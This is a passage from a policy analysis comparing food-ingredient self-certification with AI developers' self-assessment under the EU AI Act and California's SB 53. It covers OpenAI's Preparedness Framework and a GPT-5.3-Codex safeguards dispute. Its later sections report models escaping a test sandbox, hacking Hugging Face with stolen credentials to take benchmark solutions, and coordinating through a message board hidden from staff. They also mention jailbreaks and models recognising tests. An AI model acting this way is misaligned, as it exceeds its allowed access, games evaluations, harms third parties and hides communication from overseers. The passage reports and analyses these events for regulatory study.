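Ronholm and Hansen object that failing to notify would not in itself make the food unlawful, but would only give the FDA a reason to review the ingredient sooner. A company with sound evidence would have little to lose by filing, but one with weak evidence could decide it was safer not to file, since the FDA cannot prioritise an ingredient it does not know about. The rule would therefore raise the chance of detection mainly for companies that comply. They also fear that companies will rush ingredients onto the market before the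 rule takes effect to use the short form.

The list might still put some pressure on companies that stay silent. FDA officials and industry representatives told the GAO that companies buying ingredients may require or prefer ones the FDA has reviewed. These buyers could also refuse ingredients that are not on the list.

American law already has a stronger system for food packaging. Since 1997, a company that wants to use a new substance in packaging must either rely on an existing approval or notify the FDA and wait 120 days, during which the agency can object. Companies generally prefer this system to GRAS for packaging because a notice gives them exclusive rights. Congress created it by statute but has not done the same for ingredients.

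### Whether the FDA may require notice at all

In 2016 the FDA said it lacked "express statutory authority" to make companies submit notices. Two campaign groups sued, arguing that the voluntary system failed to keep food safe. In *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*, a federal district court upheld the system as a reasonable reading of the law. The court did not decide whether the FDA could choose to require notices. It deferred to the FDA under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

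A court may find the FDA's new interpretation less persuasive because it departs from the old one. The food lawyer Brian Sylvester expects legal challenges to the proposal and predicts that parts of it will not survive in their current form, according to Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026).

Congress could remove the doubt. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted four bills that would change the GRAS process. When the FDA published its proposal in August, none had sponsors from both parties. The obstacles include how much companies would have to report, who would pay for the reviews, and whether a federal law should override state rules. Some states have passed or proposed their own measures on GRAS ingredients, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the FDA's proposal effectively does not address how it would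 interact with them.

### The industry's defence

Defenders of the system argue that these substances are mostly low-risk, and FDA officials told the GAO much the same in 2010. PetfoodIndustry reports that the American Feed Industry Association, which represents makers of animal feed, has warned against abolishing the exemption, saying it has supported safe ingredients and proper animal nutrition for decades. Others warn that compulsory review would slow innovation and disrupt the food supply.

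The low-risk argument is convincing for a familiar ingredient that a company adds to another product. One international company told the GAO that it made about five assessments a year without notifying the FDA, usually for new uses of substances already accepted elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for new materials. The GAO was concerned that companies could add nanomaterials, which are engineered at a tiny scale to gain new properties, to food without the FDA's knowledge.

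Companies also have a commercial reason to notify the FDA voluntarily, because a letter in which the agency states it has no questions helps them sell to food manufacturers. They submitted about 25 notices a year up to 2008 and have submitted about 60 a year for human food since then. The total number of ingredients that companies declare safe is unknown, so it is unclear whether the share they report has risen.

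A stronger objection to compulsory notices is that the FDA has limited capacity. The agency told the court in the *Becerra* case that they would take resources from more important work. It completed 79% of its reviews within 180 days between 1998 and 2004, but only 44% between 2005 and 2008. The European Commission's competition officials faced a similar problem under compulsory notification. However, the FDA could require notices without reviewing every ingredient in depth. With a complete list, it could examine a random sample, as it planned to do in 1997.

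### How far the comparison with AI extends

AI companies also rely on their own staff to judge whether their products are safe. The GRAS record is useful evidence of the incentives this creates to choose a friendly assessor or withdraw a notice when the regulator asks difficult questions. It is weaker evidence of how often an AI company's judgments will be wrong.

Toxicologists have established methods for testing ingredients, and Congress and the FDA set the standard of safety. An AI developer may have to invent its own tests and decide what level of danger is acceptable. Unlike an ingredient, an AI model may also recognise a test and respond differently from how it would in ordinary use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence about a model.

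Toxicological assessments can be wrong, however. The FDA accepted cyclamate sweeteners as generally recognized as safe (GRAS) until research in the late 1960s raised doubts about their safety, and it later banned them.

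## Two ways out of the EU AI Act that the developer applies itself

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, let a developer decide whether its product has to follow the Act's rules. American food companies similarly decide whether their own ingredients meet a safety standard written by Congress and the FDA.

The Act regulates AI mainly by its use, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes four categories. The Act prohibits some systems, such as those for social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those used in employment and healthcare, face the strictest requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as generative AI, must meet transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems face almost no requirements. The developer of a high-risk system, which the Act calls a provider, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records,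 make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the rules before selling it.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or the loss of control over a model.

Article 6(3) exempts a provider from the high-risk duties if its system poses no significant risk. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exclude research and pre-release testing from the Act altogether. The provider needs no permission to rely on any of these provisions.

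### Leaving the high-risk list

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have treated every system on the list as high-risk, including trivial software that served a listed purpose. The European Parliament's 2023 version let a provider opt out by sending the national authority a notice explaining its reasons, and gave the authority three months to object. The final text dropped this notice and review, so the provider decides alone. EDRi and other civil society groups had called the opt-out a loophole during the negotiations.

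Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the middle column come from the Act's recitals, and those on the right are invented.

| What the system is intended to do | Example in the recitals | Example in recruitment |
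|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sort incoming documents into categories | Copy dates and qualifications from CVs into a table |
| Improve the result of work that a person has already completed | Polish the language of a finished document | Reword a letter that a recruiter has written |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Check afterwards whether a teacher departed from a usual grading pattern | Show that a recruiter rejected applicants from one university unusually often |
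| Prepare for an assessment | Translate or index documents | Translate CVs before a recruiter reads them |

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work.

### A recruitment tool put through the test

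Suppose a company sells software that handles job applications. The annex covers systems intended to analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the software is high-risk by default. A version that only translates CVs meets one of the conditions for exemption and can be exempted. The company then adds a score from 1 to 100 that predicts how well each applicant would do the job. This is profiling, so the software becomes high-risk even if the recruiter reads every CV and makes the final choice.

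Another feature rejects every application for a driving job that does not mention a licence. The company could call this a narrow procedural task because the software checks a single fact. It could also deny that this is profiling, since under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, sorting people by a known characteristic is not necessarily profiling. But the recruiter never reads the rejected applications, so a driver who described the licence in words the software did not recognise loses the chance of the job. Because the feature influences the outcome, an authority would probably treat it as high-risk.

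The company might have been reasonable to think otherwise, but that would not save it, because Article 6(3) sets an objective test.

The provider still has some control over the facts, because each condition depends on what the system is intended to do. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the definition of intended purpose, which refers to the provider's own instructions and sales materials. A company could market the licence check as a sorting aid while its customers use it to reject people. If an employer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats the employer as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, but an employer who bought a sorting aid may not realise this.

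Classification was difficult even before legislators settled on the four conditions. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 AI systems against a draft of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not, and could not decide about the other 40%. Employment was among the areas with the most unclear cases. The study suggests that informed people reading the Act in good faith will often be unsure whether a system is high-risk. It does not establish how many systems on the European market are hard to classify, because the sample was not random and appliedAI works with companies that would bear the costs of compliance.

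The study also does not measure the effect of the final conditions. They may have made some classifications easier, since it is now clear how to classify a translation tool, but they also introduced vague terms such as "narrow" and "preparatory". The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. The Commission issued a draft in May.

### When a provider gets it wrong

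Before the system goes on the market, the provider must document its assessment and register itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is public. Under the 2024 text, the provider must state in the entry which condition it relies on and summarise its grounds. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider has misclassified it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small companies.

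The provider's motive therefore affects the penalty but not the classification. Under Article 80, an authority first orders a provider that made an honest mistake to comply from then on, and the provider keeps what it earned before the order. But the authority could argue that the provider also breached the ordinary duties for high-risk systems, which carry the same maximum fine. Until authorities decide some cases, providers cannot know how much an honest mistake will cost them.

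Wrongly classifying a system as not high-risk also makes the error harder to discover. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help choose staff must tell the applicants, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. If the provider has concluded that the system is not high-risk, these rights under the Act do not apply. Anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know was used.

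Authorities have no such cases to decide yet. The first major amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for systems on the list until 2 December 2027, according to *AI Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker.

### The dispute over the register

The Commission wanted the same amendment to abolish registration for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. It defended the idea to national governments in a January presentation, its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026). The Commission had searched the whole Act for requirements it could simplify without lowering protection, and considered this one proportionate. Providers would still have to document their assessments, and the conditions for leaving the list would not change. It added that exempt providers would no longer risk penalties for failing to register.

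Governments asked whether the Commission could at least make a documentation template binding. It replied that the Act gave it no power to do so and that it saw no need at that stage. It said its guidelines would explain what the documentation should cover.

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the deletion in a joint opinion that month, arguing that it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The second argument is stronger, because competitors, journalists and rejected applicants can read a provider's reasoning in a public entry but not in the provider's own files.

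The saving for companies is also small, because a provider has to write the assessment anyway and registering only adds a short form. Authorities would have lost more, because they are expected under Article 80 to use the database when deciding which systems to check. A complete list would also make random checks possible, as it would for food ingredients.

The Council restored the registration duty in its negotiating position in March 2026, and the duty appears to remain in the amendment that took effect in July. As with the food proposal, a provider with a poor case may prefer not to register. But an authority that finds an unregistered system can at least penalise the failure to register without proving a motive.

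### Research and testing before release

The Act's research exemptions go further than Article 6(3) because they remove every duty in the Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate safeguards.

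Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid regulating products that do not exist yet. There is also a safety argument for exempting tests, because developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to measure it and might run fewer such experiments if each one carried legal duties.

The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) much narrower than the research exemptions in data protection law, which also cover commercial development. Pistillo points to a recital that separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and reads the article as covering only AI that a developer both builds and uses for science alone. The Act defines neither kind of research, so he borrows from EU chemicals law. That law limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up a manufacturing process as product research.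 Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, suggests that a model simulating how a fruit fly walks and flies would qualify for the exemption.

The chemicals analogy is imperfect because AI models are not measured in tonnes, and Apollo Research concedes that the Commission might accept science on a very large scale. Because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" models, a company might also build a research tool around a commercial model and claim that the tool qualifies even though the model does not.

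Academic researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may become liable under the Act despite its promise not to interfere with science. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that legislators overlooked this practice.

Leading AI companies build models to sell, so they depend mainly on Article 2(8). Their testing phase ends when the company releases the model or starts using it in a way that counts as putting it into service. The company, rather than an official, makes the first judgment about both.

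### When a test reaches the outside world

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Nobody at the companies had told the models to attack these targets. The Act was drafted on the assumption that an AI system reaches the world when somebody releases it.

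Neither half of Article 2(8) clearly fits. The companies were testing, which favours the exclusion. The tests had real effects, but the Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and nobody planned the escapes as trials. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it to others for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and neither company supplied these models to the organisations that the models attacked.

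Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, takes this literal view. He said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about a Euronews report. He thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

MLex (2026) quotes a contrary view from Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, who argues that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Uuk's view fits the purpose of the exclusion, since a developer has little claim to the freedom allowed for laboratory research once its experiment is inside somebody else's computers. But Scannell's view fits the wording better, and a court that fined a company for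 something the text does not clearly cover would have to explain how the company could have known that the Act applied.

### Three ways to apply the Act

The Commission has not published a settled legal theory, but its officials and people familiar with its plans have described three.

**Internal use as market placement.** The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Pistillo's memorandum, written before the incidents, gives some support for this reading. The Act covers providers that put a system into service for their own use in the EU, and under one of its recitals, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that any other reading would regulate modest AI tools used inside a company but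 not its most capable models.

This theory has several difficulties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release. The recital also exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The companies are American, so the Commission might have to show that they used the models, or the models' output, in the EU. Even Pistillo accepts that testing before any internal deployment falls outside the Act. The theory is therefore much stronger if staff were already using the model for ordinary work than if they were only testing it.

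**Effects on the EU market.** An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

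This theory is the easiest to defend as policy, because the developer keeps its exemption only while it keeps the model contained. It is harder to justify from the text, which refers to placing a model on the market, not to having effects there. A developer also would not know whether its testing was exempt until it knew the outcome of the test.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument does not depend on the escape counting as a release. Pistillo notes that the rules for the most advanced models require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat further development after the main training run as part of the same model's life.

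The theory depends on which models escaped, because the AI Act's exclusion covers testing only before a model's release. Faegre Drinker names one of OpenAI's two models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* calls the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale when it escaped, OpenAI would struggle to describe the exercise as testing before release. The other model was unreleased, so the Commission would have to show either that this model was a further development of one already on the market or that the duties apply to unreleased models.

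Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to choose an interpretation soon. He told MLex that assessing incidents one by one "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exclusion covers models that break out of their tests, because the risk arises when the technology exists rather than when the public can buy it.

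A company cannot tell in advance whether a dangerous test carries legal duties. A cautious company may therefore spend money on compliance that the law does not require, while a bolder one may assume that it is exempt. Outsiders will rarely know whether a model was in testing or already in internal use, so the company's own account of a test matters a great deal.

### What the AI Office has done

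The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and seek access to them, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine. A company can be exempt from the Act's other duties only if the facts support it, and these powers help the Office obtain those facts.

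Commentators disagree about the limits of these powers. Scannell told MLex that the Office cannot restrict a model on the European market and can only impose fines. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined, so the difference is small in practice. Neither fines nor restrictions would do much about a model that anyone can download.

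The Office is also small. According to The Next Web, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July. The unit had also struggled to get access to some of those models, including Mythos, which Anthropic agreed to share in June after months of requests.

A Commission official told Reuters that both companies had privately informed the Commission of the July incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts may be right if the Commission did not pass the information on to Parliament.

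The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent what it called a "simple request for information" to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because employees may be the only people who can contradict a company's description of a test.

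More than 30 companies worldwide received the requests, according to MLex. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Not every provider received the security questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

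By mid-October the Office had turned to the incidents themselves. It decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Virkkunen said the Office's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted more detail about the July breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Evidence that they had would support the theory based on market effects.

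The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. If so, the Commission is questioning only the two companies that disclosed their incidents, and others may conclude that it is safer not to disclose theirs.

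On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had opened no proceedings and made no finding against either company.

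The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules for an investigation, which took effect on 10 August. The companies could see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. If the Commission fined one of them, the company could ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine, and the courts would have to decide how far Article 2(8) extends. If a company persuaded the Commission to drop the case, that question would remain open for the next developer whose model escapes.

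## OpenAI's safety framework under California law

It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's safety policy covers part of what the company does before release, and a California law, SB 53, has required it to follow that policy since January 2026. OpenAI wrote the policy, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it.

### How a frontier safety framework works

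A frontier safety framework commits an AI developer to test its new models for specific dangers and add safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. OpenAI first published a framework in December 2023. This section concerns the April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which borrows some features from Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks.

OpenAI tracks three areas in which AI could cause "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two capability thresholds.

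| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
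| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research |

A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm much easier. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases such a model, and must protect the model against theft during development. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. The danger may begin before anyone outside the company can use the model, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. The framework gives pages of examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

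To classify a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. It may also use slower methods, such as testing by human experts. The scores alone don't determine the classification, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

OpenAI therefore judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The framework sets no figure for how much risk may remain. A rule-out judgment, the conclusion that the model has not reached a threshold, works like an exemption because it frees the model from the safeguards attached to that threshold.

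OpenAI also chooses which dangers to track. In the 2025 version it dropped persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, and left that risk to its usage policies. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, conclude that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

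### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews a model's test results and planned safeguards. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, ask for more research, or recommend release with or without further protections. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms, much as food manufacturers pick the experts who assess their ingredients. Leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

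Employees may request a summary of the results and raise concerns about violations. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. The framework gives nobody outside the company a right to see the evidence or appeal against a decision.

### What SB 53 adds

Until 2026 the framework was a voluntary promise. California's legislature changed that in 2025 by passing SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

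Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using models internally, but the law lets the company choose the thresholds. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every such company must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

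The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, such as an autonomous cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework addresses harm to thousands of people, so a model could in principle pose a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching any of OpenAI's thresholds.

SB 53 applies different tests to a company's conduct and its statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no exception for honest mistakes, so a court would apply an objective test. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but exempts a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances". This exemption is similar to the reasonable belief test for British journalists.

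A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The public cannot obtain these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public.

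Only the attorney general can sue for a breach. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, one maximum penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the AI Act's maximum is at least 3%. The attorney general could allege several violations, but the law does not explain how to count them. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exception among the other changes that weakened the bill.

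OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes three sets of hacking tests, which covered competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's preset level on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for the previous coding model.

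OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, since the simulated networks did not have the defenders and clutter of real ones. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule this out, a cautious choice that triggered duties the company might have avoided.

OpenAI then judged its safeguards against malicious users sufficient, although testers had found ways around them. Specialists who attacked one layer of the safeguards for 1,375 hours found six "universal jailbreaks", techniques that consistently produced forbidden answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable, reasoning that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it can detect people who use them.

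The public dispute concerned a different safeguard. Under the framework's table, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. Skill at hacking makes this more dangerous because the model might break through the controls meant to contain it.

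OpenAI was already using the model internally and monitored this use only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not be enough for the formal report on internal risks that the framework describes.

The company explained the omission in a note in the same document, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

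OpenAI also had no robust test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "internal expert judgments", including those of the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law only requires companies to keep a plan of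 their own choosing and be honest about it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Which reading the text supports

OpenAI's best evidence is in the column beside the disputed words, which describes the danger the safeguards address. According to that column, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls threatens the company's ability to manage other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If a model lacks that capability, the danger does not arise and the safeguard is unnecessary. The framework also calls the safeguards in its table "guidelines" and tells staff to begin by asking how harm could plausibly occur in the deployment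 they are considering.

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording of the safeguard better than OpenAI's. The requirement contains one condition, that internal deployment must be large-scale, and no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading would also make the cybersecurity requirement mostly redundant. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any area, which would already cover an autonomous model that is good at hacking.

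*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 framework, described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This is only one reader's summary, but it dates from long before anyone had a stake in whether it was right.

The choice of reading matters less than the argument suggests, because an appendix allows OpenAI to meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. Under both readings, the company has to ask whether GPT-5.3-Codex could conduct a long attack unaided, but the amount of proof it needs differs. If the requirement applied whether or not a model was autonomous, OpenAI needed something like the evaluations in the appendix that "show the model cannot act autonomously", and it had no robust evaluations of this kind. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI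 could rely on the absence of evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but as lacking autonomy because it had not found any. If it had applied the more cautious rule to both questions, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI reported "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Apollo Research, which tested it for deception and sabotage, found that it rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend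 on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI was making that kind of argument.

OpenAI may have been right about the model without adequate grounds for its confidence. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, though it might protect the company from liability for stating that it had complied. A court could also decide that the word "guidelines" leaves the company some discretion. SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

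### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, in July, OpenAI models hacked another company during a test. According to OpenAI (2026), the test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its products because it wanted to see the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more capable research prototype.

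The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and worked their way to a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test. They used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to break into its servers and take solutions from its database.

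OpenAI explained in July that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the models' behaviour, and planned to use their assessment in its own technical report. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff said that the agents, or running copies of the models, had cooperated for months before the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents had left each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary.

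In August, several states' attorneys general complained in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

The attack also revived the February dispute. A spokesperson had defended the missing safeguards by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, but the models in July reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI later disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every test in which models could use tools.

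That gap may not have violated the framework. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and the framework does not specify whether testing a model's abilities counts. If such testing does not count, OpenAI could have followed the framework and still left one of its most dangerous activities without those safeguards.

### Whether the July models were Critical

If either model had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI should have halted its development until it had specified stronger safeguards. Several safety experts thought the attack showed that this had happened, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not reach that threshold, OpenAI had to explain it far more fully. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the classification and referred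 to its continuing review.

Johnston believed that a plain reading made the models Critical, but also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The threshold mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most severe, such as those that give an attacker full control of an operating system. A few break-ins also do not show that a model can defeat "many" well-defended critical systems.

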